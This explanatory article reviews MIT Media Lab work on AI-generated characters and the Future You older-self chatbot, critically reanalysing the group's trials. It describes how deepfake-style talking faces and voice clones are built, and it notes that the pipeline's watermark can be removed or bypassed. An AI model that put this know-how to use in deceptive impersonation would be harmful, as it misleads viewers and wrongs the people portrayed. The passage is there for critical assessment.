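# Pattie Maes's group on AI-generated characters, Future You and AI for wellbeing

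## The 2021 proposal to use AI-generated characters for learning and wellbeing

An AI-generated character is a realistic digital portrayal of a real, historical or fictional person, with a face, voice or text produced by AI software. The same software makes deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings that show people doing or saying things they never did. The two terms apply to nearly the same things, but "deepfake" usually implies deceit, and a group of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prefers "AI-generated character" for helpful uses.

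Pattie Maes, a professor of media technology, leads the Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab. In December 2021, she and her colleagues published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* arguing that public discussion had focused on the harms of AI-generated characters and neglected what they could do for learning and wellbeing. The first author, Pat Pataranutaporn, was then a doctoral student in the group. He is now an assistant professor at MIT and, according to his MIT Media Lab profile, the founding director of the Cyborg Psychology research group.

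*AI-generated characters for supporting personalized learning and well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Danry, Leong and four co-authors, 2021) is a Perspective, a format for argued opinion. It describes promising uses, demonstrates software for making the characters, and calls for a way to trace the results back to their artificial origin. Many of the same people ran a workshop the following year at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. *AI-Generated Characters* (Danry, Leong and colleagues, 2022), written for that workshop, defines the characters as realistic renderings of faces, voices and mannerisms that appear authentic to people. A good deepfake also meets that definition and differs in purpose and disclosure, so the proposal depends heavily on how well anyone can ensure that the characters are used beneficially and disclosed as artificial.

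### How the software makes a talking face

Many deepfakes are made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. One produces images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and training sets them against each other until the fakes are hard to detect. A convincing video of a person speaking needs several such components to move the face, produce the voice and match the lips to the words. Maes's group combined components invented by others into a pipeline that a teacher or therapist without programming skills could run.

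The public version, MIT Media Lab's *AI-generated-characters for Learning and Wellbeing*, is a code notebook that runs in a web browser. The user picks a portrait from a short menu (Van Gogh, the Mona Lisa, Einstein, Lincoln, Nietzsche, Socrates) or uploads another picture, which the software crops to the face. The user then supplies either a sound recording or a video of someone performing the part. If the user supplies only sound, a stock video provides the head movements.

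Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues (2020), in *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation*, supplied the method for setting the portrait in motion. Their model copies movement from a "driving" video onto a still picture. It does so by locating a small set of keypoints in both. Nobody tells the model where these points should lie. During training it receives pairs of frames from the same video and has to rebuild one from the other, and it settles on whatever points make that possible. For each keypoint it estimates a position *d* in the driving frame, a position *s* in the portrait, and a two-by-two matrix *J* that describes how the patch around the point turns, stretches or skews. A pixel at position *z* in the new frame, if it lies near that keypoint, then takes its content from roughly this place in the portrait:

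*s* + *J*(*z* − *d*)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which gives the model its name. An earlier system, Monkey-Net, in effect omitted *J*, so it could shift patches of a face but not rotate or deform them. A second network combines the local estimates into one map that covers every pixel. It also marks areas the portrait does not show, such as the teeth behind closed lips, which the image generator has to generate from scratch. The result, produced frame by frame, is a silent video of Einstein making another person's head movements.

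The voice is the least finished part of the public pipeline. A text-to-speech system normally learns a voice from several hours of professional recordings. Jemine's 2019 master's thesis at the University of Liège, *Real-Time Voice Cloning*, released the first public implementation of a method that needs only a few seconds of speech and no retraining. One network condenses the sample into a list of numbers that characterises the speaker, a second combines those numbers with written text to produce a spectrogram (a chart of sound frequencies over time), and a third turns the spectrogram into audio. The notebook credits Jemine's work but never installs it, and typing in text only produces a message that text is not yet supported. With the public code alone, Einstein therefore speaks in the voice of whoever made the recording. *AI-Generated Virtual Instructors Based on Liked or Admired People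 Can Improve Motivation*, a 2022 conference paper from the group by Leong, Danry and colleagues, describes a fuller version that uses WaveNet, a speech generator, to read a script aloud.

Matching the lips to the sound is hard because viewers can notice a mismatch of a twentieth to a tenth of a second. Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*. Their model, Wav2Lip, blanks out the lower half of the face and redraws it to fit the audio. Earlier models had learned mainly by reproducing whole pictures of faces. The lips make up less than 4 percent of the error in such a picture, so those models were barely penalised for a wrong mouth. Prajwal and colleagues therefore added a penalty from a separate network, trained on real footage, that estimates the probability *P* that five consecutive frames match the sound. The penalty is −log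 *P*, which grows steeply as the match gets worse. This detector was right about 91 percent of the time, against 56 percent for the one in the best earlier system. They kept it frozen while the generator trained, because when it went on learning from generated faces, it began to respond to visual blemishes and became worse at judging timing. In a comparison by 14 human evaluators, Wav2Lip's videos won more than 90 percent of the votes against older methods and unsynchronised originals.

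As a last step, the notebook overlays the video with noise at 5 percent opacity for machines to detect, and adds a small label in the bottom left corner for people to read.

### The proposed uses

Most accounts of the proposal begin with teaching. MIT News' article about it, *Characters for good, created by artificial intelligence*, opens with the idea of reviving Albert Einstein to teach a physics class. The group had already created a synthetic Johann Sebastian Bach, which held a live conversation with the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in a class at the Media Lab. Pataranutaporn argues that instruction could adapt to a student's changing interests and idols, as a complement to ordinary teaching.

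For mental health, the group suggested characters that help deliver therapy, because professionals are in short supply and an estimated 44 percent of Americans with mental health issues never receive counselling. It also suggested generated scenes for exposure therapy, in which people with social anxiety face the situations they fear in controlled doses. Software of this kind can also protect privacy by laying an artificial face over a real one while keeping the expressions, so that a whistleblower, a witness or a patient describing a trauma stays anonymous without having their face blurred. Film-makers had already protected people this way in the 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, which Leong and colleagues cite.

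One of the examples is Machinoia, a device that gives its wearer two additional heads, one for a past self and one for a future self. Pataranutaporn, Danry and Maes (2021) described it in *Machinoia, Machine of Multiple Me*. A GAN generated the faces, and models of the wearer's attitudes, extracted from their social media data, controlled them. Pataranutaporn made versions of himself as a child, as an old man and as a woman, and discussed life choices with them. He told MIT News that the experience was "deep truth", a way to learn something about yourself from your own data. The group's later chatbot, Future You, grew out of the same idea.

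In 2021, these uses had different kinds of support. Teaching had prior research behind it. MIT News refers to experiments in which such characters raised students' enthusiasm and their performance on cognitive tasks, and Leong and colleagues cite a review of 43 studies with 3,088 participants that found benefits from on-screen instructors. But many of those instructors were cartoons or 3D figures, and the review dates from 2013, well before anyone could generate a plausible Einstein from a photograph. The Bach conversation delighted Ma and the students, but it was a demonstration with no measurements. The reported benefit of Machinoia comes from its inventor's own account. Therapy by a generated character was a proposal, and the shortage of therapists is a reason to want it to work but not evidence that it does.

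### Two tests of the teaching claim

The group later tested teaching in two studies. The more informative one, by Leong and colleagues, examined whether people learn better from an artificial instructor who looks like somebody they like or admire. The researchers recruited 134 people aged 18 to 35 from a university's volunteer pool and showed them a video lecture on vaccine safety, based on World Health Organization material. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two AI-generated lecturers. One had the face of Elon Musk, chosen because opinions of him differ so much. The other, "Allen Mann", had the face of a fictional person of the same age, race and gender as Musk. Both lecturers had the same voice, gestures and script, and participants knew beforehand that the instructor was artificial. They rated how much they liked and admired the instructor before the lecture and answered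 questions about their motivation and feelings after it. A week later they took a test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

Participants' attitudes differed greatly depending on whether they liked Musk. The 18 people who liked him averaged 4.28 on a five-point scale of wanting to learn more advanced material from the same instructor, compared with 3.27 for the 67 who saw Mann and 1.77 for the 13 who disliked Musk. Those who liked Musk also felt happier and less bored than the Mann group.

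People's scores on the memory test did not vary significantly with how much they liked Musk, but they did vary with how much they admired him. The 12 people who admired him most averaged 10.5, while the 16 who admired him moderately averaged 17.4. The groups are very small and the difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.045), so this is weak evidence that admiration harms learning. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw Mann.

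The positive half of the result has a further problem. Participants were randomly assigned to see Musk or Mann, but whether they liked Musk was not random. People who like him may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how readily they warm to a lecture by an AI-generated tech entrepreneur, so comparing them with everyone who saw Mann mixes those differences with the effect of the face. Comparing all the Musk viewers with all the Mann viewers avoids this problem, and the paper's figures allow a rough version of that comparison for happiness. Averaging the scores of Musk viewers who liked, disliked or felt neutral about him, weighted by the size of each group, gives about 3.0, against 2.81 for Mann, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of 67. The famous face therefore did little for the average student's mood, though it pleased some students and put off others.

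That does not refute the proposal, which was to let each student have a character that suits them, because the study did not let anyone choose. A better test would ask students to name people they admire, then give half of them a lecture from one of those people and the other half a lecture from a stranger. Leong and colleagues point out that they used a single video and cannot rule out a novelty effect. They add that the pipeline could reproduce a smile but had trouble with a frown, and that the lecturer could not answer questions.

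The second attempt removed that last limitation. In *Living memories*, Pataranutaporn, Danry and colleagues (2023) built characters that people can question, using the journals, letters and other data that a person left behind. They made characters of Leonardo da Vinci, the Japanese writer Murasaki Shikibu and the polar explorer Robert Scott. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *Living Memories*, states that such a character is "not a direct clone of a person". The researchers devised a way to score the characters' accuracy, and their system scored higher than simpler ones. They then compared talking to Leonardo with reading his journal. Talking to the character in addition to reading improved learning and the motivation to learn about him.

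The Leonardo study supports the teaching claim more strongly than the Musk study does, because learning itself improved. But the Leonardo study added conversation, whereas in the Musk study only the face varied and learning did not change. The benefit may come from being able to ask questions, in which case the character's face and fame may not matter. It may also come from going over the material twice, since participants read the journal and then talked about it. Comparing Leonardo with a plain chatbot that answers questions about the same journal would help to separate these explanations.

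Neither study compared an artificial teacher with a human one, but an experiment from outside the group did. In *Its All in the Personality* (2026), participants assembled LEGO models in augmented reality, guided by a real instructor and by three virtual ones. One virtual instructor copied the real instructor's personality, one had an ideal personality drawn from research on teaching, and one had the personality the participant wanted. The real instructor gave the clearest guidance, and participants worked most efficiently under it. Assembling LEGO is very different from following a physics lecture, but the result is consistent with the advice of Leong and colleagues that generated characters should supplement teachers, not replace them.

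### The risks, and what the watermark can do about them

The obvious danger is that AI-generated characters could be used to deceive people. Leong and colleagues give the example of a deepfaked scientist who makes unsupported claims to students who have good reason to trust the scientist. To address this, the group gave the video the two marks, which MIT News presents as helping to prevent malicious use. Jeremy Bailenson, who directs Stanford's Virtual Human Interaction Lab and was not involved in the work, praised the article for "giving a tangible roadmap" around the problems of privacy and misrepresentation.

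That seems generous to the watermark, which appears only on videos made with the unmodified pipeline. A single function near the end of the notebook adds both marks, and the licence lets anyone modify the code, so a user can remove them by deleting one line. The user doesn't even need to do that, because the notebook saves an unmarked copy of each lip-synced video before it adds the marks. Someone intent on fraud could also skip the notebook and use the models of Siarohin and Prajwal directly, since they are public too. Prajwal and colleagues urged, but did not require, that anything made with their code "must unambiguously present itself as synthetic".

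The invisible mark is the same noise image in every video, so it could show at most that a video came from this pipeline, not who made it or what footage they used. The public code also includes no tool for detecting the noise.

The marks are still useful for honest users. A teacher's Einstein clip may spread to social media, where viewers don't know it was made for a lesson, and a label in the corner prevents accidental deception. The claim in the article's abstract is only that traceability can help maintain trust in generated media, and the watermark is a reasonable contribution to that. Protection against deliberate deception has to come from elsewhere, such as detection software, the platforms that carry the videos, or the law.

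The 2021 proposal also raises the question of who has the right to recreate a person. Labels help even less here, because a clearly labelled imitation may still be one that its subject, or the subject's family, never wanted. Leong and colleagues write that researchers should seek the consent of anyone they portray, though their paper does not mention asking Musk. They call consent on behalf of the dead an open question. Such disputes have since begun to reach the courts. Worth's *Generative Ghosts Have Landlords* recounts how the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued a podcast in January 2024 over an AI-generated comedy special in his voice. The case settled three months later with a permanent ban on the defendants' use of Carlin's image, voice or likeness. The settlement binds only the parties, so it did not resolve the general question. Pataranutaporn has become more worried now that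 clones of real people are in circulation. He sees the risk as "identity itself becoming programmable", according to a news item from the MIT Media Lab.

The authors also asked who is liable if the clone of a famous person promotes harmful behaviour online. This is difficult to answer even for their own software, because one team wrote the animation model, another wrote the lip-sync model, a third joined them together, and a user supplied the face and the words. The notebook's standard open-source licence disclaims all liability for its developers, which would leave the user as the obvious person to blame. That is tolerable for a scripted video, but responsibility is much less clear for a character like the Leonardo of *Living Memories*, which composes its own answers.

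They also worried that people might come to prefer synthetic characters to human beings. In 2021 this was close to speculation, since the pipeline's characters could only recite what somebody had recorded for them, though Leong and colleagues cited research linking weaker social relationships to worse mental and physical health. The question became practical once characters could hold a conversation and people began returning to them day after day.

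## How Future You simulates a person's older self

Future You is a chatbot that plays its user at age 60. Maes's group built it with Hal Hershfield, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studies why people who want a comfortable old age fail to save for it. He thinks this is partly because their older self doesn't feel like them.

### Why people might not save for a stranger

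Future self-continuity is how connected a person feels to who they will be years from now. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the chatbot, divides it into three parts: similarity (how alike the present and future selves seem), vividness (how clearly the person can imagine the future self) and positivity (how favourably they regard that self). These parts can vary separately, so someone who pictures a lonely old age in great detail might score high on vividness but low on positivity.

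The philosopher Derek Parfit described a boy who starts to smoke, knows that he may suffer for it fifty years later, and hardly cares, because he does not identify with his older self. Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues applied the same reasoning to retirement saving in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011). For people who feel estranged from their older selves, saving is like giving money to a stranger. If that is right, making the older self more familiar should lead people to save more.

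Hershfield's early evidence was correlational. In 2009 he and his colleagues showed people seven pairs of circles, ranging from barely overlapping to almost coinciding (reproduced in Knowable Magazine's *Making friends with your past and future selves*). Participants chose the pair that best matched how similar they felt to themselves in ten years' time. Those who chose more overlap were more willing to wait for a larger payment. Among 155 adults in the San Francisco area, those who felt more similar to their future selves also owned more, even after the researchers allowed for age. But the causation could run the other way, since people who expect to be well off in ten years may find it easier to identify with their future selves.

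An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing what people see and then measuring what they choose. Hershfield and Goldstein's team had 50 young people wear virtual-reality headsets and look into a virtual mirror. Some saw a digital copy of their present selves, and the others saw a version aged to about 70. Everyone then divided an imaginary $1,000 among four uses, including a retirement fund. Those who had seen the older face put an average of $172 into the fund, compared with $80 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

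Two later experiments needed no headset. In one, 38 adults chose on a web page how much of their salary to save, next to a picture of their own face at its present age or at retirement age. Those who saw the older face chose to save 6.2 percent on average, against 4.4 percent for the others. They also reported somewhat more continuity with their future selves, which statistically accounted for much of the difference in saving. These results support the theory better than the 2009 correlations do, but the samples were small and the retirement money was imaginary. People also chose during or shortly after the encounter, so Hershfield and colleagues could not say how long the effect lasts.

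In *Saving for retirement*, Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with real money in a trial of 48,853 customers of a Mexican retirement fund. Hershfield also worked on the trial. For a month, half of the customers received messages inviting them to take a selfie, see it aged by about 20 years, and decide how much to save for the person in the picture. The other half received ordinary reminders to save. In the selfie group, 412 people (1.7 percent) made a one-time contribution, compared with 355 (1.5 percent) in the control group, so the selfie group had 16 percent more contributors.

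The Future You paper cites this 16 percent as evidence that images of the future self change behaviour, which is a generous reading. The trial's researchers registered two main outcomes in advance: whether customers signed up for regular deposits, and whether they made any voluntary contribution at all. Neither changed significantly. The researchers report that they added the count of one-time payments later, and they caution that the selfie may simply have drawn attention to the savings decision. However, only 28 percent of the group took a selfie, so the average understates any effect on those who did. UCLA Anderson Review reports a stronger result from another field study in Mexico, in which about 3 percent of people encouraged to think about their future self signed up for automatic saving, compared with 1 percent of the control group.

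### What letters and headsets lacked

Writing a letter to one's future self is a much cheaper way to bring that self to mind. In *Temporal distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Chishima, Liu and Wilson (2021) randomly assigned 738 people in Japan to write to themselves a year ahead, to write back as that future self, or to write only about their present life. Both kinds of letter immediately reduced negative feelings and increased positive ones. In an earlier study by Chishima and Wilson, which Knowable Magazine describes, high-school students wrote to their future selves, and some then replied as those selves, making the exchange more like a conversation. A month later, those who had replied reported more career planning and more willingness to study than those who had written only the first letter.

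But letters do not always help. Sugimori, Yamaguchi and Kusumi (2024), in *Writing to your past-self can make you feel better*, asked 150 Japanese undergraduates to write a compassionate letter to themselves five years ahead. Afterwards, 89 were in a worse mood and 44 in a better one. The researchers suggest that such a letter can make people anxious by reminding them of what they have yet to achieve. In April 2020, most of Chishima's participants expected the pandemic's effect on their lives to ease within a year, so looking ahead may have been a relief. The effect seems to depend on the future people imagine, and letter writers have to imagine it themselves.

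The designers of Future You also objected that letters demand imagination, which some people have more of than others. Virtual reality supplies the images but requires a headset. One virtual reality study, *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior* (van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues, 2022), came close to what the designers wanted. Convicted offenders conversed with an aged avatar by alternating between their present and future perspectives, so they had to speak for the future self themselves. A week later, they reported less drinking and overspending than before.

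The complaint about equipment does not apply to the Mexican selfies, which needed only a phone. But the selfies lacked a life story and the ability to answer questions. A large language model (an AI system that is trained on text and writes replies to what it is given) could provide both.

### From questionnaire to conversation

The 2024 system has four modules, which the user completes in sequence. The first, the Life Story Interface, is a questionnaire with open text boxes. It asks for the user's name, age, pronouns, location and most important people, then for a low point, a turning point and something they are proud of. These last three questions draw on the Life Story Interview, which psychologists use to elicit an account of someone's life. The user then describes the career, finances, family and daily life they would like at 60.

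Next, the user uploads a portrait, and StyleCLIP, an AI image editor, adds wrinkles and white hair. The screen plays a time-warp animation for the few seconds this takes. The system edits the portrait without information about the user's health or habits, so the result does not predict how the user will age.

GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, then writes what the designers call a future memory, an invented life story told from old age. The software inserts the questionnaire answers into a template that introduces an interview with "a successful" member of the user's chosen profession, now 60, who can "give definitive advice and life lessons". The user's low point and turning point become events from the character's distant past, and the user's hopes become things the character said when young. The software adds probing questions on each topic, has GPT-3.5 answer them in parallel to save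 time, and joins the answers into one backstory.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the example of a user who would like to teach biology full-time at a high school in Boston and is excited about helping children learn about the natural world. From this, the model generated the memories of a retired biology teacher. The teacher recalls helping a struggling student improve their grades and pass the class, and seeing the student's face light up. The teacher also remembers a field trip to a nature preserve, where the pupils were excited to learn about plants and animals. The user had mentioned neither the student nor the trip; the model added them as incidents typical of a teaching career. The story is plausible, but it would suit almost any biology teacher and includes nothing specific to Boston.

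The chat looks like an ordinary messaging app, with the aged portrait as the older self's profile picture. The system first tells users that they will be talking to a simulation. Hidden prompts then make the model open the conversation. It introduces itself, mentions that the future might turn out differently, and explains what became of its dream, beginning with "when I was your age". It then tells happy family stories and describes a life project that mattered to others. After that, the user can ask anything. Once they have exchanged 16 messages, a button appears that lets the user thank the older self and leave, but the user can also keep talking.

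### A successful older self

A successful character gives a user who cannot picture life at 60 a detailed and attractive picture of it, built from their own goals, which should make the future self more vivid and easier to like. Hershfield told MIT News in *AI simulation gives people a glimpse of their potential future self* that this gives users an anchor and can turn anxious rumination into something "more concrete and productive". Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* reports that the group simulated only positive outcomes in a 2026 experiment because imagining negative futures can increase distress.

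The template makes the older self less realistic because it has a place for hardships the user has already been through but none for hardships between now and 60, and it assumes that the chosen career worked out. A user wondering whether to teach will hear from a contented teacher, but would have heard from a contented lawyer after typing "lawyer". The conversation may strengthen someone's commitment to a goal they have good reasons to pursue, but it provides no evidence that the goal is wise or likely to be achieved. Anne Wilson, the psychologist behind the letter studies, told Science News that a chatbot could help people envision attainable goals, but that one that reinforces unattainable fantasies could do the opposite.

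The reminder that the future may differ is meant to correct for this. Pataranutaporn calls the simulation "not a prophesy, but rather a possibility". But a casual remark at the start of a chat does little to offset a detailed life story, especially when the template also asks for "definitive" advice. MIT News reports that different answers to the questionnaire produce a totally different conversation. Filling it in twice would probably work better than the reminder, because users would see how much the older self depends on what they typed.

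Journalists who tried the public version received mostly positive accounts of their futures. In The Wall Street Journal's *AI has shown me my future*, a reporter chatted with a simulation of herself at 80, which told her that she would live in the suburbs, take a family trip to Thailand with the grandchildren, and never lose her "passion for creating positive change". In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, the reporter received ten paragraph-long messages before he could type anything, most of them generic and largely positive. When he asked about regrets, the chatbot replied that he had neglected his mother to finish his first book, and that she had died unexpectedly before it came out. Although the template favours success, the model can evidently still invent a painful event in response to a question about regrets, including one about a real person in the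 user's life.

Emphasizing the resemblance between the two selves may also have a drawback. The designers chose phrases and shared goals that signal similarity, but they also cite *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*. If, as that title states, people are more likely to act on their intentions when they feel close to a future self who is unlike them, an older self that mostly repeats the user's present hopes could comfort the user without changing what they do.

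Pataranutaporn and colleagues name three possible misuses: an inaccurate picture of the future that harms present behaviour, a character that endorses bad behaviour, and over-reliance on such systems in making decisions. The first and last could happen without a malicious operator, for example if a user turns down another job because of the teacher's happy career. MIT News adds a deliberate abuse, in which a company shows potential customers a future self who did well in life because they bought its product. The team said in 2024 that it was adding safeguards against misuse, and Maes said that she did not want people to become dependent on the tool. The button that appears after 16 messages fits that aim because it offers users a way out, but it does not make them stop.

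### Public release, funding and data

The group also opened the system to the public. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Future You*, reports more than 60,000 users in 190 countries. These figures show wide curiosity, but not how many people came back or whether the conversation helped them.

The page credits support from KASIKORN Business-Technology Group (KBTG), a Thai bank's technology company. Four of the 2024 paper's eight authors worked at KBTG's laboratory, including Kavin Winson, one of the three lead authors. A bank has an interest in a tool that might persuade young people to save, and saving can be in the user's interest too. But a bank would also be well placed to build the kind of sales pitch that MIT News warns about, though nothing suggests that KBTG has done so.

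According to the MIT Media Lab, the team anonymises users' questionnaire answers and conversations and keeps them for research. The 2024 system sent the chats to a Google Sheet, and users' words also passed through GPT-3.5, the commercial model that wrote the replies. Such material is hard to anonymise because, even without a name, a hometown, a career plan, the people someone loves and the worst moment of their life may together identify them to anyone who knows them. The questionnaire asks for all of these because detailed answers make the older self more convincing.

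## What the 2024 and 2025 trials of Future You found

Maes's group has run two randomised trials of Future You. In the first, reported in 2024, people felt closer to their older selves and less anxious straight after one conversation. In the second, in 2025, people again felt closer to their older selves, but there was no reliable effect on anxiety. Neither trial followed anyone beyond the session.

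### The 2024 trial

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 and kept 344 in the analysis. Of these, 73 went through the whole Future You procedure, from the life-story questionnaire to the chat. Another 76 filled in the questionnaire and had no chat, and 92 got no treatment and only answered the before-and-after surveys. The remaining 103 talked to a generic chatbot, which, according to UCLA Anderson Review, could not process personal information. Everyone rated their feelings and their future self-continuity on 7-point scales just before and just after the session. The average changes were:

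| | Future You | Generic chatbot | Questionnaire only | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Negative emotion | −0.63 | −0.38 | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |

The trial measured anxiety by asking people how anxious they felt at that moment, on a checklist of emotions, so it can't show whether the chat helps anyone with an anxiety disorder.

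Points on a scale are hard to judge on their own. A standardised difference divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread of individual changes within them (the pooled standard deviation). For continuity, the gap between Future You and the generic chatbot is 0.36 points and the spread is about 0.55, which gives 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The published means and deviations give these values for Future You's advantage:

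| Future You compared with | Generic chatbot | Questionnaire only | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Negative emotion | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Future self-continuity | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

Future You looks most effective when compared with no treatment, but that comparison can't separate the effect of talking to an older self from the novelty of the session or the effect of chatting with any bot. Anxiety also rose in the untreated group, perhaps because participants were tired of answering the same questions twice, and this slightly widened the difference between the groups.

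The generic chatbot is a fairer comparison for emotions. Negative emotion and feeling unmotivated both fell significantly more after the generic chat than with no treatment. On anxiety, Future You did better than the generic chatbot by 0.56 points (*p* = 0.059). If the two chats had the same effect, a gap at least this large would occur about six times in a hundred, just above the usual cut-off of five. The result is compatible with no advantage and with an advantage of more than a point, so it remains unclear whether an older self calms people more than an ordinary chatbot does.

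The questionnaire is the tougher comparison for continuity, because people who only described their lives and hopes gained about half as much as people who also saw the portrait and chatted with their older self. The researchers report the difference as significant (*p* = 0.040), but a simple two-group test on their published means and standard deviations gives about 0.07, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The portrait and the chat may therefore not have added much to overall continuity.

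Future You did increase similarity, which rose by 0.58 points, compared with 0.13 for the questionnaire alone, a clear difference. Vividness rose by 0.47 and 0.33, which is not a clear difference, and the four groups did not differ significantly on positivity. This is surprising for a system designed to give people a detailed and attractive picture of old age. The survey's wording may partly explain it. The similarity questions asked about the self at 60, the age the chatbot plays, while the vividness and positivity questions asked about ten years from now. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers hoped for higher similarity ratings, which would be easy to do after chatting with a friendly 60-year-old character who had their name, face and ambitions.

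The groups showed no significant differences in optimism, self-esteem, self-reflection, insight or concern for future consequences. Positive emotion fell by 0.20 points in the Future You group, but the groups did not differ reliably. On agency, the sense of being able to pursue one's goals, the only significant difference was between the generic chatbot and no treatment. Concern for future consequences matters most here, because raising continuity was meant to make people act with their later lives in mind, and this was the trial's closest measure of that. It changed by −0.01 in the Future You group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues accept that envisioning a future may not be enough to make people pursue it, and they suggest pairing the chat with behavioural goals.

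### Participant numbers that do not match

The four groups add up to 344 people, but some of the published test statistics imply 380. The anxiety test, for example, has 376 degrees of freedom, which should equal the number of participants minus the number of groups. Recalculating that test from the published means, standard deviations and group sizes gives about 5.1, which matches the reported 5.13, while 380 people should have given a result closer to 5.6. So 344 is probably right, and 376 looks like a mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier stage of the analysis.

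On the project page, Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a preregistered trial with 188 participants, while the chatbot's own website, MIT Media Lab's *Say Hello to Your Future Self*, lists 344. No combination of the four groups adds up to 188, so the lower number isn't a count of only some of the conditions. It could come from an earlier round of data collection, but that is a guess.

On a 2025 poster, Pataranutaporn and colleagues also give the results as percentages, including an "18% reduction in anxiety" compared with the control group. The poster doesn't give the score they used to calculate the 18 percent, and the paper's results table lists only changes, so readers can't tell how anxious people were at the start.

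A more serious concern is that the groups ended up uneven, with 73 people in the Future You group and 103 in the generic chatbot group. The gap could be due to chance, or to people dropping out of the longer Future You procedure. If people did drop out, those who finished may have been the ones who liked the idea of meeting their older self.

### The 2025 trial of text, voice and avatar

The second trial tested whether a more lifelike older self works better. Pataranutaporn and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Claude 4, a language model from Anthropic, and recruited 92 people in the United States, aged 18 to 40. They randomly assigned 23 to each of four conditions. One group typed to an older self, as in 2024. Another spoke with it and heard it answer in a clone of their own voice. For a third group, software also animated the aged portrait so that its lips and face moved with the voice.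 The control group talked to a generic chatbot with a stock, gender-neutral voice and a neutral face. The conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes.

After adjusting for starting scores, all three versions raised continuity more than the control did, by 0.76 points for voice, 0.74 for the avatar and 0.60 for text. According to the published procedure, everyone, including the control group, first answered questions about their present lives and future goals. If so, those questions can't explain the extra gains, and this is better evidence than the 2024 trial gave that the older self contributes to them.

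The two trials found different effects, though. In 2025, vividness rose most (by 0.86 to 1.08 points over control), positivity rose with text and voice, and similarity did not rise reliably. In 2024, similarity stood out. In the 2025 trial, the researchers asked about the self 30 years ahead throughout, which may be why vividness rose more than before, but this doesn't explain why similarity no longer rose reliably.

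The three versions did not differ significantly on any measure of continuity. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that future-self systems don't need expensive avatars, which would make them easier to offer on cheap phones and slow connections. This is reasonable practical advice, since nobody has shown that the avatar is worth its cost. But a trial with 23 people per group will usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, so one version could have had a moderate advantage that went undetected. Participants also complained that the avatar lagged and that its lips were out of step with the words, which put it at a disadvantage.

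The format did seem to affect what people talked about. Software that sorted the messages by topic put 52.6 percent of those in the text chats under careers and business. Reflections on life and the future made up 31.1 percent of messages with the avatar, 26.0 percent with voice and 18.7 percent with text. The researchers suggest text for planning a career and voice for exploring one's identity. However, these are percentages of messages rather than people, so a few talkative participants in a group of 23 could shift them a lot.

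### No emotional gains over the control group

In the abstract of the 2025 paper, the researchers write that all three versions significantly strengthened "emotional well-being, and motivation compared to control". Their comparisons with the control group do not support this. After they adjusted for starting scores and corrected for the number of tests, no version did better than the control on anxiety, feeling overwhelmed, relaxation, energy, motivation or hope.

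The claim seems to come from a different set of tests, which compared each group with itself before and after the chat. Hope rose significantly in all three Future You groups, by 0.33 to 0.37 points, but not in the control group. Motivation rose with text and voice. These results don't show that Future You raised hope more than the generic chatbot did, because a change can be significant in one group and just short of significance in another even when the two changes are almost the same size. The researchers also tested the difference between the changes directly and found no reliable difference. Before-and-after changes can also come from other things that happen during a session, such as nerves wearing off, and comparison with a control group is meant to remove those effects.

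With about ten measures in each of four groups, around two results would reach significance by chance alone. The changes in hope with the avatar and in vividness with all three versions are too strong to dismiss as chance, but the changes in motivation, energy and feeling overwhelmed have *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05, where significant results due to chance tend to fall.

A differently worded abstract of the same study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues omits the claim about wellbeing compared with the control group but keeps the claim about continuity, which the data support.

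The second trial therefore did not confirm the 2024 anxiety finding, but it was too small to overturn it. Its control group also talked to a chatbot, so the relevant 2024 figure is the standardised difference of 0.37 between Future You and the generic chatbot. With 23 people per group, a trial has only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of that size.

### Whether Claude 4 made a better older self

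Pataranutaporn and colleagues also report that moving from GPT-3.5 to Claude 4 improved "aggregate user experience metrics" by 40.8 percent, though no users took part in the comparison. The researchers took five real profiles from their database and had software play those people in ten-turn conversations with older selves run by Claude 4, GPT-3.5, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. Another language model, GPT-4, scored the transcripts on eleven measures, including anxiety, motivation, continuity and trust. The 40.8 percent is the increase from GPT-3.5's average score of 4.37 to Claude 4's 6.15.

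Claude 4 may well play the part better than a much older model, but at best the scores show which transcripts GPT-4 rated more highly. Scales for anxiety and continuity ask people about their own feelings, and here GPT-4 filled them in for people who did not exist. Qwen 3's average of 1.32 is so low that a technical fault seems at least as likely as poor conversation. The test also used only five profiles, and there is no check that GPT-4's scores predict how real users feel.

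The 2025 trial can't establish the researchers' further conclusion that the quality of the model matters more than whether the older self writes, speaks or has a face, because all four human groups used Claude 4. The text version of the older self beat a generic chatbot by 0.60 points of continuity in 2025 and by 0.36 in 2024. A better model could explain the larger gap, but so could the changes in age range and survey questions between the two trials. Randomly assigning people to an older self run by one model or the other, with everything else the same, would test the model's effect directly.

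### Persuasion as a benefit and a danger

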